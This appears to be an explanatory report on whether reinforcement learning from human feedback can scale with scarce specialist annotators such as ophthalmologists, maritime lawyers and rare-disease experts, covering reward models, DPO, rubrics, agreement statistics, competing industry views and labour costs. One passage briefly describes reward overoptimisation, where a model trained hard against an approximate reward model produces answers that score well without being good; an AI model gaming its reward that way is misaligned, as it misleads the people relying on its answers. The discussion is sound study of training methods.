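# Can Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Be Scaled with Niche Specialist Annotators?

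## What specialists do in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, but people can recognise it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues gave an influential early demonstration by training software on games and simulated robotics. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the software did, according to *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used the method on a language model, InstructGPT, in 2022, and then on ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages in building a chatbot.

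Many of the judgments come from crowd annotators, who are paid to compare answers and have no qualifications in the subject. Their judgments are often good enough for everyday questions, but less obviously so for questions about an eye complaint, a salvage claim at sea or a disease with a few hundred known patients. A specialist, someone qualified in the narrow field, can judge answers to such questions, but specialists are few and their time is expensive. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues consider RLHF in general very difficult to scale up because it needs high-quality human labels. Whether developers can scale it with specialists depends partly on how the training process uses their judgments.

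### One question, two answers

In a hypothetical case, a patient tells a chatbot that since this morning they have had flashes of light at the edge of one eye and many new floaters, the specks that drift across a person's vision. The developers sample two answers from the model.

Answer A explains that the gel inside the eye shrinks with age and pulls on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. It calls this common and usually harmless, and suggests an eye test in the next few weeks. Answer B gives the same explanation but adds that a sudden onset can mean the retina has torn or is detaching, and that the patient should have the eye examined that day because a detached retina can cause blindness. Both answers are fluent, and A is probably more pleasant to read.

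An ophthalmologist picks B. The two answers, together with the label marking B as better, form a preference pair.

A crowd annotator could easily have gone the other way. A's explanation is accurate; the trouble is mostly in what it leaves out, and to notice an omission the annotator has to know what belongs there. Fluency can also mislead. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. (This is an easy case, and many family doctors would catch it too. The hard cases are those where they would not.)

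The developers collect many such pairs and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for any question and answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard link between scores and labels, the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

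P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.6, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31, that a judge prefers B. The ophthalmologist preferred B, so the reward model was wrong, and its error is −log(0.31), or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average error over all the pairs. If A then scores 0.5 and B scores 2.0, the probability rises to 0.82 and the error falls to 0.20.

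This formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A preference pair therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good enough, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers had told the patient to wait a few weeks, the ophthalmologist would still have had to choose one, and the reward model would have learned nothing about same-day examinations.

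The usual procedure also discards how strongly the ophthalmologist preferred one response. Annotators often rate their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers keep only which response was preferred, so a missed retinal detachment counts as much as a clumsy sentence. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by training its reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

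In the last step, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No ophthalmologist takes part. This makes the method attractive when specialists are scarce, because a label given once can shape thousands of answers that no specialist reads. But the reward model only approximates the ophthalmologist's judgment, and training hard against an approximation tends to produce answers that score well without being good. If alarming answers won most of the eye-related pairs, the finished chatbot might tell every patient with dry eyes to go to the emergency department.

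To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is a number the developers choose. An answer that has become twenty times likelier than it was adds log(20), about 3, to that measure; with β at 0.1 it must earn an extra 0.3 in score to pay for itself. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one gives the reward model's mistakes more room.

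### DPO, rubrics and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to produce that answer than the starting model was, multiplies it by β, and uses the result in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then directly widens the gap between B and A. This is simpler and needs less computing, which saves engineers time, but the ophthalmologist still has to provide just as many preference pairs.

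A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. For the patient above, an ophthalmologist might allot 5 points for advising a same-day examination, 3 for mentioning that a shadow or curtain across the vision is an emergency, and 1 for plain language, and subtract 2 for recommending eye drops. Answer A gets 1 point out of 9 and answer B gets 6. The rubric score reflects B's omission of the curtain warning, which the preference pair did not show. Lambert reprints a template for science questions that calls for 7 to 20 criteria per question. An AI judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, can apply the rubric, and developers can use the total as a training reward.

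A verifiable reward comes from a check that needs no human opinion. In mathematics, a program compares the final number with the known answer and returns 1 or 0; for computer code, it runs a set of tests. A medical version could reward the model for naming the right diagnosis in old cases where an examination confirmed or ruled out a detachment. Specialists already made those diagnoses during ordinary care, so the check may need little extra specialist time. The check would not measure whether the model's answer got a frightened patient to a clinic.

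### Reading measures of agreement

One ophthalmologist can be wrong or careless, so developers often give the same items to several annotators and measure inter-rater agreement, meaning how closely their judgments match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they gave the same label. It flatters. Two people who toss coins between A and B will agree about half the time, and McHugh, in a guide to rater reliability, credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with pointing out that annotators who do not know the answer will still sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

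kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two ophthalmologists each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 90. If each calls half the answers unsafe, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each calls only ten unsafe, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.44, although they still agree on 90 answers. The gap can be wider in real data. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.027, because nearly all the answers were the same. Dangerous answers may well be rare, and catching them is a large part of the reason to hire specialists, so a study that reports only percent agreement or only kappa is hard to interpret.

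Competing scales assign verbal labels to kappa values. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch, who created the best-known scale, called their own cut-offs completely arbitrary. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, who thought a kappa of 0.61 was too low to call "substantial" where errors can harm patients.

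| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.39 | fair | minimal |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | moderate | weak |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

Basic kappa suits categorical labels. For numerical scores, such as rubric totals, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is high when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than between the annotators. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives the usual interpretation, in which values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. But a value means little unless readers know which of the coefficient's ten forms was used, because each form has its own assumptions.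 Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to state the form they used.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, with categorical or numerical labels, and with missing labels, which is useful when busy specialists each label a different part of the data. The customary thresholds are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

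None of these measures shows that the annotators are right. Two ophthalmologists who trained under the same teacher can make the same mistake and still have a perfect kappa.

### What a specialist's judgment counts as

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and agreement is a sensible test for only some of them.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge. InstructGPT worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they chose annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers themselves. Under *evidence*, annotators tell the developers something they don't know, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. Under *authority*, annotators' judgment binds the developers because of who the annotators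 are. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers consent.

Specialist annotators most naturally provide evidence about facts. Coyne uses the example of medication dosage, where there is a right answer and developers have no advantage in finding it. The same is true of how urgent sudden flashes and floaters are. For such questions, developers should choose annotators for their expertise, and agreement among annotators is informative because it suggests they are converging on the right answer.

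Extension fits awkwardly here because developers who know nothing about retinas have no views on retinas to extend. For the same reason, they cannot write the reference labels that companies commonly use to check annotators. Companies must instead have other specialists do the checking, which uses more scarce specialist time, or wait to see what happened to the patient. Coyne allows for developers whose only preference is that the model get the facts right, but those developers should select annotators exactly as they would for evidence. A specialist could also apply a written company policy, such as one on when the chatbot must send people to a doctor.

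Authority is the least suitable basis for relying on specialists' judgments, because ophthalmologists are not a representative sample of the people the chatbot's advice will affect. How many patients it is worth frightening to catch one more retinal detachment is partly a question of values, and a medical degree gives no special standing on that part.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators for each. Coyne's argument is about coherence, but the split would also save money. For example, an ophthalmologist could judge urgency and clinical accuracy, and someone paid less could judge tone.

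### Three meanings of "scale"

People who disagree about whether specialist feedback scales are sometimes talking about different things.

Scaling can mean getting more specialist-hours from a single field. A specialist-hour is an hour, paid or donated, that a specialist spends judging answers or writing rubrics. The number of specialists and their pay limit how many hours are available. An ophthalmologist who needs five minutes per preference pair labels twelve in an hour. InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 questions, and labeling one pair for each at that pace would take 2,750 specialist-hours. InstructGPT covered every subject, so a single field may need far fewer hours.

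Another is *coverage of more fields*. Labels about retinas are unlikely to help much with salvage law, so each new field needs its own recruits, instructions and check on annotator agreement. A company that finds all the ophthalmologists it wants could still fail to cover the narrowest fields, where the whole profession may be a few dozen people.

The last is *more improvement per hour*, which requires no extra specialists. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each question, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs from one reading of the question. The gain is smaller than it looks, because a model learns much the same thing from pairs that share a question. Lambert also reports that preference pairs work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so a company that moves to a new model may have to go back to its ophthalmologists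 for fresh labels. A rubric or a confirmed diagnosis is tied to the question rather than to a particular model's answers, so the same hour of work can serve several generations of models, at least until medical knowledge changes.

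## Four views on whether specialist feedback can be scaled

The market view is that AI laboratories can buy as much specialist time as they need. The leverage view is that they need only a little, if they use it well. The scarcity view is that narrow fields have too few specialists, who disagree too much, for RLHF to work. The outcomes view is that specialists' opinions are becoming less important because models can learn from real-world outcomes.

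Few people defend any of these views in full. Company heads tend to imply theirs in interviews and funding announcements, and researchers imply theirs through the methods they choose.

### The market view

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write tests and rubrics for AI models (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why anyone would pay a poet $150 an hour. Foody answered, in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, that a good poet teaches a model something once and the model then applies it "across billions of users". An ordinary hour of a specialist's time helps a few patients or one client, so a laboratory can afford to outbid the clinic or the law firm.

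The arithmetic supports Foody's view, at least for large professions. Recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the 2,750 specialist-hours of an InstructGPT-sized labelling job would cost $1.1 million. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). An ophthalmologist with a full clinic might turn down $400 an hour, but a laboratory could offer five times as much and the whole job would still cost less than Mercor pays its contractors in two days.

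Foody also argues that laboratories will go on paying for specialist knowledge. In many areas of law, he told Cowen, the right approach is "not written down or codified" and exists mainly in experts' heads, so a model can't learn it from the web and someone has to supply it. A year later, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that as models become more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". A Chinese-language feature on this workforce, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), shows one mechanism. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their models still get wrong. When they do, each improvement in the model disqualifies some of the people who could write such problems a year earlier.

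Foody has an obvious financial interest in the market view. According to the same announcement, Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation that makes little sense unless laboratories and other companies keep buying expertise. Mercor's competitors mostly imply the same view in how they recruit. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, presented its AI training programme as a way to help its members take part in the AI economy.

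These numbers are weaker evidence that specialist feedback can be scaled than they seem. The five million experts Mercor counts in its network are people who might work, and only a small fraction do on a given day. Scale's total includes people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. $4 million a day divided among 30,000 contractors is about $133 each, which pays for twenty minutes of the civil rights attorney's time. Most of these contractors must earn much less per hour than the attorney, or work very little.

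The workers in the Chinese feature describe falling pay, harder tasks and shorter deadlines, which suggests an ample supply of copywriters and screenwriters, many of whom had lost other work. By contrast, higher pay can persuade ophthalmologists to work evenings, but training a new one takes at least about a decade. If only thirty clinicians treat a disease, 2,750 hours would require about 92 hours from each. Foody's reasoning about poets might apply even there, but a laboratory would need all thirty to agree, and some may not want the money.

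Companies that pay for specialists' time can also get less human judgment than they think. One retail expert in the feature had to write problems that a model couldn't solve. After the time allowed for each problem was cut from eight hours to three and a half, she began asking chatbots to write them.

### The leverage view

Foody's remarks also support the leverage view, though that view implies that laboratories could get by with less of what Mercor sells. He divided training data into material that a model reads and learns from, and "some way of measuring success", such as a rubric. He called the second kind more valuable because the model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the score each time.

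Suppose an ophthalmologist spends an hour on a rubric for the patient with flashes and floaters, and the developers have the model answer that question 160 times during training. An AI judge scores all 160 answers, so the ophthalmologist doesn't have to read them. In the same hour, the ophthalmologist could have labeled twelve preference pairs at five minutes each. This comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's advantage, because 160 scores for one question mostly teach the model about that question, while twelve pairs could cover twelve different complaints.

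Specialists can also check AI judges. Suppose an ophthalmologist and an AI judge score the same 200 answers, which takes the ophthalmologist about seventeen hours. If the judge agrees with the ophthalmologist as closely as a second ophthalmologist does, the developers have a reasonable case for letting it score the next 100,000 answers alone. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health advice, uses physicians' rubrics and an AI judge in roughly this way.

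Feedback can sometimes come from work specialists have already done. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a 2025 review from the Mayo Clinic by Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, describes a project by Hein and colleagues on chest X-rays. Hein's team used an AI-based measure to compare a model's draft reports with reports radiologists had written in the course of their jobs, then automatically turned the results into preference data, so the radiologists didn't have to label anything new.

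The choice of cases also matters, because a laboratory gains little by asking an ophthalmologist about questions that a model already answers well. In *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) write that they focused their collection of expert data on subjects that the existing training data covered thinly. They also tuned automated tests to be "as closely aligned with human judgements as possible". The leverage view is an inference from these design principles; Chen and colleagues do not promise that a few hours will be enough in any field.

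In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. Judging 1,000 preference pairs would take an ophthalmologist 83 hours, a thirty-third of the time the InstructGPT-sized job would take. But some such datasets consist of example answers for the AI to imitate, which take much longer to write than a pair takes to judge. Jafari and colleagues conclude that if so few examples can shape a model, one specialist's peculiarities can shape it too.

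Cowen also objected that taste is whatever a rubric fails to capture, an idea he traced to Immanuel Kant. Foody replied that people with taste could compare pairs of answers instead, until the model had learned their preferences. That is a fair reply, but it gives up some of the benefit of rubrics, which were supposed to replace comparisons because comparisons are slow to collect and go out of date. How much this matters depends on the field. An ophthalmologist can probably specify most of what makes advice about a detached retina safe, while a maritime lawyer may find it harder to write down what makes a settlement offer shrewd.

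### The scarcity view

Vahdati and colleagues write that RLHF needs substantial feedback from radiologists, which has "thus far hindered its adoption in the field". They give no figures, and other obstacles, such as patient privacy, could also have contributed. Still, radiology is a big specialty, and radiologists write the sort of text that developers want a model to produce every day. If RLHF has struggled to get enough feedback there, its prospects look poor for a disease with thirty specialists.

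The case about disagreement comes from Jafari and colleagues, who had three psychiatrists rate the same AI answers about mental health and found that their ratings matched poorly. The usual remedy is to average more people's ratings. If r is the intraclass correlation for one specialist's scores, the reliability of an average over k specialists is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3, seven specialists must score each answer for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. That is almost a quarter of a thirty-person field, and getting seven opinions on every item would increase the 2,750 hours to 19,250. Disagreement therefore makes the shortage of specialists worse, and the smallest fields may need the most specialists per answer.

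Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats disagreement as random error around a shared standard. Jafari and colleagues think that much of the disagreement they saw arose because their psychiatrists had different but individually coherent ideas about good care, for example about whether a chatbot must explicitly remind people that it is not a professional. They argue that an average of such ratings corresponds to "no expert's actual clinical judgment". Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but would not make it match any psychiatrist's judgment.

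Jafari and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that having the specialists talk until they agree would help. First, the psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes practising together on the rating scales, and after much more discussion their ratings might measure conformity to the group. Second, agreement would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Third, one of the psychiatrists told them "there's no blood test for a good response," and discussion can only uncover a right answer if there is one.

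This last reason is the most important, but it also applies least well to other fields. Ophthalmologists who disagree about whether a retina is torn can settle the question by looking into the eye, although they may still disagree about how readily to warn patients of a possible tear. Law falls somewhere in between. Maritime lawyers routinely argue opposite sides of a salvage claim for their clients, and sometimes a court then decides who was right.

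None of these researchers fully holds the scarcity view. Vahdati and colleagues think RLHF could benefit radiology and point to AI judges as a way around the shortage. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, ask others to repeat it with more specialists, and say that expert evaluation "remains essential". They want developers to stop forcing a consensus. Specialists would declare their clinical approach before they start, developers would keep the resulting ratings separate, and a person would review answers on which specialists disagree. This would change how developers use specialists, but it wouldn't obviously reduce the number they need.

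Foody told Cowen that he wants some consensus among poets but probably not too much, since unusual judgments help to cover unusual cases. That seems right for poems but is less reassuring when annotators are judging whether a message contains a risk of suicide.

### The outcomes view

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they raise an objection to expert feedback that applies however many experts there are. An expert judges a model's advice before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". They argue that relying on it usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't discover a better strategy if its grader doesn't appreciate that strategy.

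A model might learn that a combination of mild symptoms not mentioned in any textbook often precedes a retinal tear, and recommend that a patient with those symptoms be examined the same day. An ophthalmologist who doesn't know the pattern would find this needlessly alarming and prefer a calmer answer, and training on that preference would remove what the model had learned. A reward based on what the examination found would have reinforced it.

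A model trained on specialists' preferences can do better than those specialists would unaided, because people can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have written. It stops improving only where the specialists no longer recognise the better answer. Silver and Sutton illustrate this limit with examples from history. A model trained to match the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

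Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. They expect systems in other fields to learn in a similar way, with rewards taken from exam results, heart rate, sleep or the measured strength of a material. People would still contribute by reporting outcomes, such as whether a headache has gone. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to produce better help than an expert's advance opinion of the treatment.

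Both have repeated the argument since. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying "the knowledge that humans already have" leaves open how AI can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton too now has a commercial interest in the argument. His company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

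A looser version of the outcomes view, more often implied than stated, holds that general training will lift models past specialists in every field, with or without special effort in each. Researchers who train models sound less certain. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them what technical obstacle might still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI excels at everything people have put into a benchmark or training environment but still falls short in practice. He thought this unlikely, and said that reinforcement learning already produces some of the needed generalisation. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, agreed about the obstacle and added that weaker judgment in some areas or an inability to check themselves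 might hold models back.

Millidge also gives a reason to doubt that general training is enough by itself. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, an older model with a nearly identical design and far weaker results, and credits almost all of the difference to training data that is larger and much closer to the skills people test. If he is right, somebody has to decide which skills to target, but that person doesn't have to be a specialist, since much of the data he has in mind is synthetic, meaning that models wrote it.

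In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that data shortages will slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it. It is responding to the objection that better data depends on human experts, who can no longer provide it once AI is smarter than they are. Forethought accepts that progress relies on improving data quality and that laboratories currently pay experts for some of their data. This leaves open what would replace experts in narrow fields. Silver and Sutton's answer is outcomes, but these are harder to get in some fields than in others. A proof checker responds in seconds, while a court may take years to decide a salvage claim, and most claims never reach court. After someone receives advice about depression, any change can take months to appear and can have many other causes.

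### Where the views are compatible

The market and leverage views are compatible, and Foody holds both. Mercor sells rubrics, and the more a laboratory pays for an hour of a specialist's time, the more reason it has to get as much training as possible from that hour. The two views differ mainly on how much specialist work the industry will end up buying.

The leverage view is also compatible with half of the scarcity view. Vahdati and colleagues argue that radiologists' feedback is in short supply, so developers should let AI judges do more of the work. The leverage view is harder to reconcile with disagreement among specialists. An AI judge that follows a specialist's rubric also follows that specialist's philosophy. If three psychiatrists would write three incompatible rubrics, someone has to choose among them before the judge can be used, and the choice matters more when specialists give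 fewer hours of feedback.

The market and scarcity views disagree about how many specialists are available, though the market view could be right about ophthalmology and the scarcity view about a very rare disease. Money does not help resolve a disagreement about values.

Silver and Sutton's proposal is compatible with the leverage view. In the system they sketch, the model computes its reward from signals such as heart rate and users' feedback adjusts that reward, so "a small amount of human data" can support a great deal of autonomous learning. A specialist could plausibly help decide which outcomes should count, which would take hours instead of months. But they disagree with Foody, who expects models to need more specialist knowledge as they improve, because they expect experience to "dwarf the scale of human data". Both predictions could still prove right, one after the other, if laboratories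 buy a lot of specialist data for a few years and then stop.

On both the scarcity and outcomes views, collecting specialists' preferences is a poor long-term plan. But the outcomes view is of little help in fields where outcomes are slow or ambiguous, and mental health may be one of them. If Jafari and colleagues are right about psychiatrists and nobody can measure the results of a conversation, developers will have to rely on contested opinions.

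### The questions of fact

Much of this dispute would shrink if people knew the answers to six questions.

1. How many specialist-hours can a laboratory obtain in a narrow field, and how quickly does the price rise as it buys more? The market view needs hours to keep coming after the first willing specialists have given theirs.
2. How often do specialists judge answers differently from crowd annotators and generalist professionals? If a family doctor and an ophthalmologist choose the same answer in 95 pairs out of 100, the problem becomes one of finding the other five.
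3. How closely do specialists agree with one another, and what causes the rest? Clearer instructions can reduce careless errors and misunderstandings. They can't do much about rival ideas of good care.
4. How much specialist feedback does a model need before further feedback stops helping, and does a rubric or a confirmed outcome go further than a preference pair? The gap between 83 hours and 2,750 could decide whether thirty clinicians are enough.
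5. Can an AI judge with a specialist's rubric match specialists as well as they match one another, including on rare and dangerous answers and on answers from newer models?
6. When a model and a specialist disagree, which of them does the eventual outcome support? If it is usually the model, the specialist's preferences may be making it worse.

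## How many specialist hours are available and what they cost

A laboratory can estimate how many specialist hours are available to it each year by multiplying the number of people in a field by the share who would do the work and the hours each would give. Professional bodies publish usable figures for the number of people. The share and the hours are mostly guesswork, partly because specialists have reasons to decline that have little to do with pay.

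### Headcounts

Ophthalmology is a narrow field but a large profession, with an estimated 275,551 ophthalmologists worldwide in 2023, a fifth more than in 2015, according to *Global eye care workforce 2023 estimates released*, a notice from the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness. Insight, an eye-care news site, reports that half of the ophthalmologists in the 156 countries that supplied data work in six countries. This concentration matters less for AI training than for patients, since an ophthalmologist in Delhi can judge an answer about floaters for a laboratory in San Francisco. Some of the answer still depends on local knowledge, such as where a patient can get an eye examination on a Sunday night.

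Counts of ophthalmologists in the United States differ by about 7,000. ABMS (2025), the umbrella body for boards that certify medical specialists, lists 25,888 people with active certificates from the ophthalmology board. Becker's ASC's *11 numbers ophthalmologists need to know* gives 18,948 active ophthalmologists, of whom 17,528 mainly treat patients, citing a 2022 report by the Association of American Medical Colleges. Retirement probably explains much of the gap, because about 15% of certificate holders across all specialties are 75 or older. Retired ophthalmologists might be good recruits because they have time and the signs of a torn retina haven't changed, although their knowledge of newer drugs may be out of date.

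Maritime lawyers are harder to count. The Maritime Law Association of the United States had about 2,200 members in May 2026, according to GrayRobinson, the law firm of its new president. That figure includes judges, professors and people from the shipping industry, and the Maritime Law Association's *About the MLA* lists a membership class for law students. But it leaves out maritime lawyers who never joined. In Washington State, 308 of the bar's 41,177 members named maritime law as a practice area in 2024, according to Washington State Bar News' *An Intro to Your Local Female Maritime Bar* (2024). Washington has big ports, but its 308 suggest that the country has more than 2,200 lawyers who do some maritime work. These figures don't measure how many of them could judge a difficult salvage claim.

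For rare diseases, the closest to a general specialist is a clinical geneticist, a physician who diagnoses and manages inherited conditions. The United States had 1,421 board-certified clinical geneticists in January 2024, with none in Alaska, West Virginia or Wyoming, according to *Number of certified specialists* (American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics [ABMGG], 2024). Only 151 people held the board's certificate in medical biochemical genetics, which covers inherited disorders of metabolism. ABMGG (2026) reports 104 new clinical geneticists in 2023 and 102 in 2025, with no examination in between, so the field gains about fifty people a year before subtracting retirements.

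A single disease can have far fewer experts. In fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP), muscles, tendons and ligaments gradually turn to bone. An injection into a muscle can set off new bone growth, so a chatbot that gives an FOP patient ordinary vaccination advice could do permanent harm. Kaplan, Al Mukaddam and colleagues (2025), in *Medical guidelines for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva*, brought together all 21 members of the international council on the disease and seven consultants, from 15 countries. The list certainly leaves out some doctors who treat FOP patients, but it also includes dentists, a laboratory scientist or two and a representative of a parents' group.

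US government pay statistics have no separate category for maritime lawyers or clinical geneticists, and FOP experts hold ordinary posts in a dozen professions.

| Field | People | Who the figure includes | Typical earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists, world | 275,551 (2023) | Reported totals for 156 countries, estimates for 38 | Differ widely by country |
| Ophthalmologists, US | 17,528 (2022 report) | Those who mainly treat patients | $456,784 a year on average in Las Vegas, the best-paying city |
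| Maritime lawyers, US | About 2,200 (2026) | Association members, some of them not lawyers | No separate official figure |
| Clinical geneticists, US | 1,421 (2024) | Physicians with board certification | No separate official figure |
| FOP experts, world | 28 (2025) | Council members and consultants | No separate official figure |

Ophthalmologists in Las Vegas earn an average of about $220 an hour, assuming a standard working year of 2,080 hours. Ophthalmologists elsewhere earn less on average, and many work longer hours, so $220 is a high estimate of usual hourly pay in the clinic.

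### Pay and spending in late 2026

*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs provides the broadest evidence on pay. It tracks the public job boards of companies that recruit people to train AI. On 4 December 2026, median rates for medicine and nursing across 15 platforms ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. Median rates for law across 11 platforms ranged from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO.

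These are advertised rates, not records of payment, so they don't show whether anyone qualified took the job or how many hours they worked. The medical category also mixes nurses with surgeons, and some platforms hire mainly in countries where pay is lower, so the low end of each range is a poor guide to what an ophthalmologist costs. Surge AI's median was $300 for roles in law, medicine and finance combined. The tracker's separate ranges for medicine and law both top out well below that, so it is hard to tell which specialists were offered $300.

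Reports about individual professions give higher figures. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour "and beyond" for lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking AI judges cheaply, puts the cost of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. That figure and the civil rights attorney's $400 are maximums, and most people presumably get less.

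Even the highest platform median for medicine, $180 an hour, is below the Las Vegas ophthalmologist's $220. A specialist in that position might still accept $180 for an evening hour, when the clinic is closed and they wouldn't otherwise be earning. A laboratory that wants daytime hours, or specialists who don't much need the money, probably has to pay closer to the oncologist's rate.

Laboratories rarely disclose what they spend on human data, but their suppliers' finances give a rough idea. The Star reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, which would come to almost $1.5 billion over a year. Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. That figure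 is gross, so it includes what Handshake pays its workers. The two companies' customers therefore seem to be spending around $2.5 billion a year, and probably more, because Mercor can only make a profit by charging them more than it pays out.

Even at $500 an hour, buying 2,750 specialist-hours in each of a hundred narrow fields would cost only about $140 million. A thousand fields would cost about $1.4 billion, which starts to approach what customers already pay these suppliers in total. So the market view is right about budgets, at least for any one field.

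It is harder to say how fast the price rises as a laboratory buys more hours. Advertised rates don't show this, because a platform that pays $180 may be hiring different people from one that pays $37, rather than paying more to recruit additional people from the same profession. The growth of Handshake and Mercor shows that suppliers can quickly recruit tens of thousands of professionals, but most of them come from fields far bigger than clinical genetics.

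### Why specialists turn the work down

Many specialists are already overworked. *The 2019 US medical genetics workforce* surveyed 491 practising clinical geneticists, who on average worked 50 hours and saw 23 patients a week. They said that 39% of nonemergency patients waited more than three months for an appointment, and many worked at institutions that had been trying to fill a geneticist's post for over three years. The 2,750-hour job equals 55 of those working weeks. If it replaced their normal work, about 1,265 patient visits would be lost.

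A later survey, *The 2023 medical genetics workforce in the United States* (Lyon, Maiese and colleagues, 2025), found that 35% of genetics professionals had some burnout, though 94% had no plans to leave the field within a year. Two-thirds of the respondents were genetic counselors, so the figures may not fit physicians exactly. They suggest that these professionals are tired but like their jobs, so an AI laboratory would be hiring them for evening work on top of those jobs.

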